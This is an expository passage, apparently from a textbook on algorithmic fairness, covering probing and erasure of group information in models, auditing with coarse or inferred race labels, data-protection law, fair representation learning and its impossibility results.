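The network trained on everyday images can't have learned to detect race in X-rays, yet race could be predicted from its output as well as from the disease models'. The test detects information that was already in the image and survived processing. Suppose a network produces two numbers, one tracking illness and the other race. A diagnosis based only on the first number ignores race, but a new final layer can still read race perfectly from the second. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) adds that the result of such a test depends partly on the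 data used to run it, so the result is not a fixed property of the model.

To find out whether a model uses the information, a tester has to change that information and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting information from the internal representations of BERT, an early language model. They trained a simple classifier to predict a property of each word from these representations, removed the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

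A classifier could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left BERT's own accuracy at 94%. A word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, was also easy to detect, and deleting it cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy only to 90%, so most of the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information. Across the six properties tested, how easily a classifier could detect a property was almost unrelated to how much BERT used it.

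Deletion can remove too much, because other useful information may share the same directions in the representation. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by explicitly giving the deleted property back to the model and checking whether its accuracy recovered. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise deletion methods. Deletion can also remove too little, because a method that removes only linear patterns may miss nonlinear ones.

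A tester can also swap the information instead of deleting it, as in the paired male and female versions of university applications. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes activation patching, a kind of swap that replaces numbers inside the model. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) applied both kinds of swap to Mistral-7B as it predicted how different groups of Americans would answer survey questions. Parts of the model arranged the groups much as their real opinions did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the request, including details such as religion and political party, moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

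Even when a model doesn't use group membership, its results may differ by group because the groups in the test data differ in other ways. Glocker and colleagues checked this by resampling their test data so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. In one of the two datasets, the gap in wrongly declaring patients healthy disappeared. In both, a gap in detecting fluid around the lungs remained for Black patients. Resampling helps separate gaps explained by age and disease rates from gaps that are not, but it cannot correct diagnoses that were already wrong in the data. That problem requires checking the target.

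### The groups an audit can see

All of these tests require group labels, which are themselves a representation. If a hospital records Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", an audit that uses its records merges them too.

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured the disparities that broad racial categories hide, using records of 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients could give a broad racial group or a more specific one, which produced 26 detailed groups within four broad ones. The researchers tested five risk scores, including three they trained themselves: one for hospital admission, one for death or transfer to intensive care, and one for a return visit within three days.

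They measured the performance of their three models in four ways. For each measure, they compared the standard deviation across the four broad groups with the standard deviation across the detailed groups within each broad group, averaged over the four. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more within the broad groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much. For instance, the models did significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients overall on all three outcomes, although the hospital's broad category for Brazilian patients was White.

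Small groups produce noisier estimates, so the detailed groups could vary more by chance. Movva and colleagues therefore reduced the broad groups to the same average size as the detailed ones. The broad groups still varied less in the same nine cases. For admission and for death or intensive care, a group's size was not significantly related to how well the model performed for that group, so too little data was probably not the main cause.

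The groups differed in their symptoms, in how often the outcomes occurred, and in how the same feature related to those outcomes. Nurses give each arriving patient an urgency score. Within three of the four broad groups, the link between that score and later deterioration varied among the detailed groups, much as a record meant something different for each group in the family history example.

The results come from one hospital, and only about 20% of patients reported a detailed group. The researchers treated the remaining patients in each broad category as a single detailed group, so they probably missed many differences among the 117,000 patients recorded only as White.

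Estimates for more detailed categories also have larger margins of error. Cuban patients made 779 visits. If 3% of those visits were followed by a return within three days, as in the data overall, there were about 23 returns, and an estimate of the share the model missed could have a standard error of 10 percentage points. An auditor can pool several years of data or report a range, but a result that isn't statistically significant does not prove equal treatment.

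### "Other", "unknown" and binary gender fields

Auditors often drop people who don't fit the main categories. In the census data that Simson and colleagues used, "some other race" covered 15.8% of people, and one option they tested was leaving this group out of training. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, excluded patients whose race was "Unknown" or "Other" when they tested whether chest X-ray models encode race. Excluding these patients makes sense for a test of race prediction, since they may have little in common, but the audit then has no results for them.

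Keeping a category for unknown values can cause different problems. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined a method for correcting bias that assumes the smallest group is the disadvantaged one. For age, the smallest group was the 778 people whose age was unknown, so the method treated them as disadvantaged.

A form that offers only "male" and "female" forces non-binary people to choose one or leave the field blank. An audit then counts them in a group they may not identify with, or drops them for missing data. Either way, it can't measure how the system treats them. Adding a third option allows an audit to count them separately but doesn't guarantee a precise result. If 1% of 10,000 loan applicants choose it and half of them would repay, the lender has only 50 people for estimating the approval rate among those who would repay. If that rate is 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 points. Elstner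 and Potthast's measure of individual coverage may help because it does not depend on the size of a group.

### Inferred group labels

When an organisation has no record of race, auditors may infer it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial or ethnic groups. The auditor then weights each person by these probabilities, so someone with an 80% chance of belonging to a group has a weight of 0.8 in that group's results.

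The weighting can hide discrimination. In the earlier example, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in district 1, and the rest live in district 2. Suppose there are 100 creditworthy applicants in each group, and an auditor infers group from district alone. If the lender approves only the applicants in district 2, the auditor correctly estimates approval rates of 80% for A and 20% for B. But if the lender approves every member of A and no member of B, the auditor estimates 68% and 32%. The estimated gap is 36 points instead of 100 because the auditor cannot detect unequal treatment of people who live in the same district.

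Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a formula for this error. Let $m$ be the share of all creditworthy applicants the lender refuses, $m_w$ the weighted estimate of that share for group B, and $s$ group B's share of creditworthy applicants. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error in the probability of belonging to B among creditworthy people who were refused, and $\epsilon'$ the average error among those who were approved. In a large sample, the estimate is wrong by

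$$\frac{(1 - m_w)\,m\,\epsilon - m_w\,(1 - m)\,\epsilon'}{s}.$$

In the second case, $m = 0.5$, $m_w = 0.68$ and $s = 0.5$. Everyone refused belongs to B, but their average probability of belonging to B is 0.68, so $\epsilon = -0.32$. Everyone approved belongs to A, but their average probability of belonging to B is 0.32, so $\epsilon' = 0.32$. The formula gives −0.32, which is the estimated refusal rate of 68% minus the true rate of 100%.

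A real auditor doesn't know $\epsilon$ or $\epsilon'$, because calculating them requires the missing labels. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying plausible values for each and reporting the resulting range of disparities. Asking a random sample of applicants for their race would narrow that range, if enough of them answered.

### Rules on holding group data

Privacy and discrimination laws can restrict the data that these tests need. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on this list, so disparities by sex or age are easier to audit.

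The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a further exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers may process this sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

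U.S. federal regulations require many mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex for other consumer loans. Under certain conditions, lenders may still ask in order to test their own compliance with the law. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional disparate impact. Companies therefore have less reason to collect the data, although the order does not stop them from testing for such impact.

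## Removing group information from a representation

An organisation that finds group information in its records can try to remove it. Redaction and rubric embeddings do this for text, while rebalanced bins and smoothed encodings do it for single features. Fair representation learning, a more ambitious approach, learns a function that turns each person's whole record into a new one. The new record should keep the information needed for the task and reveal nothing about the person's group. Anyone could then train a model on the new records without considering fairness.

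### Describing people by prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, divided the work between two parties. An impartial party designs the representation, and a vendor who may care only about accuracy builds models on it. The representation describes each person by their similarity to a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the original records. If $d(x, v_k)$ is the distance between person $x$ and prototype $v_k$, the person's membership of that prototype is

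$$M_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}.$$

An applicant at distance 1 from one prototype and 2 from another belongs 73% to the nearer one and 27% to the other. If the nearer prototype predicts a repayment rate of 0.9 and the other predicts 0.4, the applicant's score is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.77.

The program looks for the prototypes and predictions that minimise

$$A_z \sum_k \left| \bar M_k^A - \bar M_k^B \right| + A_x \sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat x_n \rVert^2 + A_y \sum_n \ell(y_n, \hat y_n).$$

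Here $\bar M_k^A$ is group A's average membership of prototype $k$, $\hat x_n$ is a reconstruction of person $n$'s record from the prototypes, and $\ell$ measures how badly the score $\hat y_n$ predicts the outcome $y_n$. The sum penalises differences between the groups, lost information and poor predictions, and the designer chooses the weight of each penalty.

On the Adult income data, men's and women's average memberships differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. Zemel and colleagues also used the representation to predict age, a task it was not built for. Compared with a model trained on the original records, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions fell by more than 97%.

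However, equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose everyone in group A belongs 50% to each of the two prototypes above, while half of group B belongs 90% to the first and 10% to the second, and the other half the reverse. Average membership in each prototype is then 50% for both groups, so both have an average score of 0.65. But everyone in group A scores 0.65, while half of group B scores 0.85 and the other half 0.45. A lender with a cutoff of 0.70 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

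### Training against an adversary

A stricter approach trains a second model to find whatever group information is left. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used four neural networks. An encoder $f$ produces the new record, a classifier $g$ predicts the outcome from it, a decoder $k$ tries to rebuild the original record, and an adversary $h$ guesses the person's group. Training solves

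$$\min_{f,g,k}\ \max_{h}\ \ \alpha L_C\big(g(f(X)), Y\big) + \beta L_{Dec}\big(k(f(X), A), X\big) + \gamma L_{Adv}\big(h(f(X)), A\big),$$

where $A$ is the group, $L_C$ and $L_{Dec}$ are the errors of the classifier and decoder, and $L_{Adv}$ is the adversary's success. The networks take turns. The encoder, classifier and decoder adjust their weights to lower the total, then the adversary adjusts its own to raise it.

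For demographic parity, the adversary's success is

$$L_{Adv} = \Pr(\text{guess A} \mid A) + \Pr(\text{guess B} \mid B) - 1,$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing. Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's success is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any decision rule that uses the representation. As in Feldman and colleagues' test, the proof treats a lender's decisions as guesses about the group. With approval rates of 60% and 40%, those guesses would score 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is exactly the gap, and the best adversary does at least as well. So if the best adversary scores 0.05, no lender can produce a gap of more than 5 points, even deliberately.

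Madras and colleagues tried this on the records of more than 60,000 patients, grouped by whether they were over or under 70. They trained the encoder without any information about the ten tasks it would later be used for, each of which was to predict whether a patient would claim for a particular condition. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Across the ten tasks, unfairness averaged 0.16 with their representation and 0.26 for models trained directly on the original data. Of the five methods they compared, theirs was the fairest on seven of the ten tasks, with a small loss of accuracy.

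The theorem requires the best possible adversary, but training produces only a fairly good one. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research in which an attribute seemed well hidden from the adversary used in training, yet new classifiers with the same design could often extract it. An auditor should therefore test a finished representation with fresh classifiers, including more powerful ones.

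### Word embeddings after "debiasing"

Someone who already has an embedding may prefer to edit it rather than train a new encoder. Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 method finds the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she", then sets each gender-neutral word's component in that direction to zero, so "nurse" ends up equally close to "he" and "she".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender associations survive this removal. They tested embeddings edited with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and embeddings trained to concentrate gender in one number, which users can then drop. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original embeddings, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. In a separate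 test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and used it to predict the original association of 4,000 others.

| Embeddings | Clusters that match gender | Associations guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first method | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| With the gender direction removed | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Original, second method | 100% | 98.7% |
| With the gender number dropped | 85.6% | 96.5% |

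The associations survive because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to mark down résumés containing one of these words and would then mark down those containing the others too. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. Their study shows that the information needed to discriminate remains, but it does not measure how much discrimination would result, because they tested words rather than decisions about people.

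### Erasing every linear trace

Ravfogel and colleagues' method removes one direction after another from a representation until no linear classifier can detect gender. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing, but a small neural network still predicted gender correctly 85% of the time. Elazar and colleagues removed directions in the same way in their deletion experiments on BERT.

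Later work made the linear part simpler. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the direction between the two groups' averages gave similar protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear model can beat a constant guess at predicting the group if and only if the groups have the same average embedding. It also gives the smallest change that achieves this. With two groups, the formula reduces to

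$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The fraction estimates how far a person lies along the line between the two averages, taking account of how the numbers vary together, and the formula moves the person back by that amount.

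This can also work inside a language model. A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. *LEACE* proposes applying the formula to every layer in turn so that later layers cannot recover the information removed from earlier ones. An employer could use résumés labelled by sex to calculate the two averages at each layer of its screening model, then remove the difference whenever the model reads a new résumé. Unlike redaction, this would also act on clues that nobody had listed.

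Decisions can still be very unequal when the averages are equal. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, $q$ and $z$, and that half of the men and half of the women would repay a loan.

| Applicants | $q$ | $z$ | Score, $q + 0.5z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Men who would default | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Women who would repay | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Women who would default | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

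Men and women both average 0.5 on $q$ and 0 on $z$, so the formula removes nothing. Yet a lender that uses this linear score with a cutoff of 1 approves every man who would repay and no women. An accurate lender would use $q$ alone, but one that learned from biased decisions might not. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related points that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal, and that hiding the group overall is different from hiding it among people with the same outcome. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the second problem in biographies, where gender might be hidden across the dataset but detectable among nurses. They adapted their method to remove gender within one profession at a time.

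Recent research tries to defeat nonlinear classifiers as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) adjusts embeddings until the groups' whole distributions match, rather than only their averages. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They find that less is lost with embeddings from more capable models, which keep different kinds of information better separated. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that protection is complete if the new representation is independent of the attribute and a decoder given the attribute can rebuild the original embedding perfectly. The proof assumes that both conditions hold for the entire population, which nobody can confirm from a sample.

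These methods partly address Gonen and Goldberg's criticism. Removing every linear trace of gender is now easy, and the best nonlinear methods make gender much harder to recover. But "nurse" is close to "caregiver" partly because the jobs are similar, so an embedding that lost every association with gender would also lose some of the words' meaning. There is less evidence on how well these methods work for people who belong to several groups. *KINDER* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated erasure methods on one attribute at a time, and a method that hides sex and race separately may leave Black women identifiable.

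### Matching whole distributions

Adversarial training is unstable, because each network's target keeps moving as the others learn. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adversary with a fixed target, a bell-shaped distribution. The encoder is trained to predict the outcome while pushing each group's representations towards that distribution. If every group matches it exactly, the groups also match each other.

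To compare distributions they use the characteristic function,

$$\varphi_Z(t) = E\left[e^{i\langle t, Z\rangle}\right],$$

which is the same for two distributions only if the distributions are identical. For the standard bell curve it equals $e^{-\lVert t \rVert^2/2}$. The training penalty is the average squared difference between this value and each group's own characteristic function at randomly chosen points $t$. A simpler version matches only the averages and variances. It guarantees that logistic regression cannot detect the group, for the same reason as in *LEACE*.

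The table shows results on the Adult data. After training each representation, the researchers had a separate classifier guess people's sex from it.

| Method | Income predicted correctly | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| An earlier adversarial method | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| An earlier method without an adversary | 84.2% | 77.6% |
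| Matching whole distributions | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| Matching averages and variances | 85.0% | 67.9% |

Both new versions predicted income better than the earlier methods and brought the accuracy of guesses about sex almost down to the baseline. Neither needs a person's sex as an input after training.

The last column looks more reassuring than it should because about two-thirds of the people in the data are men. Suppose a representation consists only of a yes-or-no income prediction for 1,000 people, and men make up 170 of the 200 people with a "yes" and 505 of the 800 with a "no". The best guess is "man" either way, which is right 67.5% of the time, the same as guessing without the representation. Yet 25% of the men have a "yes", compared with only 9% of the women. Balanced accuracy, which weights men and women equally, would detect this difference. Sinigaglia and colleagues report balanced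 accuracy in other comparisons, where their method matched or beat the strongest earlier one on four datasets.

The method has to learn a new representation for each task, which the researchers consider worthwhile for the accuracy because training takes little compute. It worked best when it represented each person with one to three numbers. The researchers acknowledge that it becomes less effective with longer representations and that most fairness benchmarks are too simple to test this.

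### What equal selection rates cost

Suppose a method succeeds completely and the representation $Z$ is independent of the group. Every record is then equally common in both groups, so for any rule $g$,

$$\Pr(g(Z) = 1 \mid A) = \Pr(g(Z) = 1 \mid B).$$

If group information is completely removed from a representation, demographic parity holds for every decision based on that representation alone, whether it concerns loans, insurance or advertising. This is the purpose of the method, but it means that parity holds even when the groups really do differ in the outcome.

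Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum cost. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the groups' base rates, the shares of each group that would repay, and let $p$ be the approval rate they share. If a lender approves 40 people in a group where 50 would repay, it must refuse at least 10 who would repay. If it approves 40 where only 30 would repay, at least 10 of them must default. So each group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and $p$, and

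$$\mathrm{Err}_A + \mathrm{Err}_B \ge |b_A - p| + |p - b_B| \ge |b_A - b_B|.$$

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the representation or learning method. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows the fewest possible errors for a lender that can otherwise predict repayment perfectly.

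| Approval rate in both groups | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 40 points |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

At a 50% approval rate, the lender mistakenly approves people in group B who will default, which may harm them as well as the lender. At 30%, it mistakenly refuses people in group A who would have repaid. Overall accuracy can hide these errors if one group is small. For example, if group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the 50% approval rate produces an overall error rate of only 2%, all of it in group B.

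Relaxing parity lowers the minimum sum of the error rates by the same number of points. If the lender allows a gap of 5 points in approval rates, the error rates must still add up to at least 15 points.

The bound measures error against the recorded outcome, which may itself be wrong. If 50% of both groups deserve approval but biased records show only 30% for group B, approving half of each group could be exactly right, and the 20 points counted as error would correct for the bias in the records. How much parity reduces accuracy in practice depends on whether the difference in base rates is real.

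A designer who trusts the recorded outcomes can train the representation to hide group membership only among people with the same outcome, by giving the adversary each person's outcome during training. The goal is then equal opportunity or equalized odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Both allow a perfect predictor. Equal error rates in the two groups, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives as another alternative, also allow one.

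### Why no representation is fair everywhere

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a sanitised representation could make any learning method fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed representation can do this for every population.

Any rule that approves some people and refuses others must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. If it treats everyone in one group alike, somebody in the other group must get the opposite decision. In a population made up only of people like the approved person and the refused person, the rule would approve everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The only representation that prevents this gives everyone the same record, which makes it useless.

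That population is extreme, but milder changes cause the same problem. Suppose a bank designs a representation that sorts applicants into "strong" and "weak", with half of each group in each category. A new branch attracts different customers, and 80% of its group A applicants are strong, compared with 30% of its group B applicants. If a lender at that branch approves the strong applicants, the two groups' approval rates differ by 50 percentage points, even though the representation was balanced when the bank designed it.

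Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a branch where the ratio of the two groups among applicants differs from the ratio in the training data. That difference alone would not break parity, because parity compares rates within each group. A change in which members of each group apply could break it.

They also prove a result about equalized odds for two different tasks with the same population. Unless both groups have the same base rate in each task, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every rule built on it. For example, if a representation allowed perfect predictions of both loan repayment and car insurance claims, a lender could use the claims prediction to decide on loans, and those decisions could violate equalized odds. Preventing this would require making at least one of the predictions imperfect.

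Several weaker guarantees are still possible. A designer who knows a population's distribution can achieve demographic parity for that population, and most papers on fair representations assume this setting. If the population then changes, the guarantee weakens gradually. When the mix of records within each group shifts by at most 5%, each group's approval rate can change by at most 5 percentage points, so the gap between two groups can grow by at most 10. A bank could therefore compare each branch's applicants with the design population and rebuild the representation when the two differ too much.

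A designer can also protect only against a less hostile user. Lechner and colleagues distinguish a malicious decision-maker, who looks for a rule that discriminates, from one who only wants accuracy. Protecting against an accuracy-seeking user requires only that the most accurate rules be fair, so the representation can keep more information, but the designer has to know the task. Lechner and colleagues also show that adding the same feature can make this user's decisions more or less fair, depending on which other features are present, so the designer has to test all the features together.

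### The objection that balancing discriminates

Making groups indistinguishable can mean treating individuals differently because of their group. In Zemel and colleagues' full model, each group has its own weights for calculating distances to the prototypes, so a man and a woman with identical qualifications can get different representations. Fair normalizing flows, which Sinigaglia and colleagues treat as the previous state of the art, uses a separate encoder for each group. In American hiring, processing applicants differently by group comes close to adjusting test scores by race or sex, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids.

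One reply is to use group labels only during training. An encoder like Sinigaglia and colleagues' doesn't take the group as input when it processes a new applicant, so two people with the same original record always get the same new representation. This answers the complaint that the system applies different rules to different people, but not the complaint that the designer chose the rule to equalise results. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and 40% of each group is approved, ten in every hundred people from group B are approved although they will default, while ten in every hundred from group A are refused although they would repay, which gives them a grievance even if the encoder didn't use their group label.

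The stronger reply is that the original record was already unfair. If a test or a past decision understates one group's merit, a lender that trusts it is discriminating, and balancing restores the result that accurate measurement would have given. This is again the conflict between Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions, so balancing is easier to defend when a second measurement shows that the recorded gap is false. Without such evidence, equal rates are a policy choice, not a technical correction, and the organisation should defend them openly. Zemel and colleagues themselves noted that group membership can have a real correlation with the goal, and called for a form of control that forces neither equality nor quotas.

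Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, avoid group balance altogether and aim to treat similar individuals alike. Their example is a search for a "brand strategist" on the German job site Xing. The top ten results had a balanced mix of men and women, yet a man with 139 units of work experience ranked 5th, while a woman with 123 and a higher education score ranked 30th. Their representation $\phi$ should satisfy

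$$\left| d\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\big) - d(x_i^*, x_j^*) \right| \le \epsilon$$

for every pair of people, where $x^*$ is the original record without the protected attributes. This is Friedler and colleagues' limit on distortion, with one important difference. They measured distances between people as they really are, while Lahoti and colleagues have to use the recorded features. If postcodes reveal ethnicity or test scores understate one group's ability, two equally able people will already look different in $x^*$, and the method will preserve that difference.
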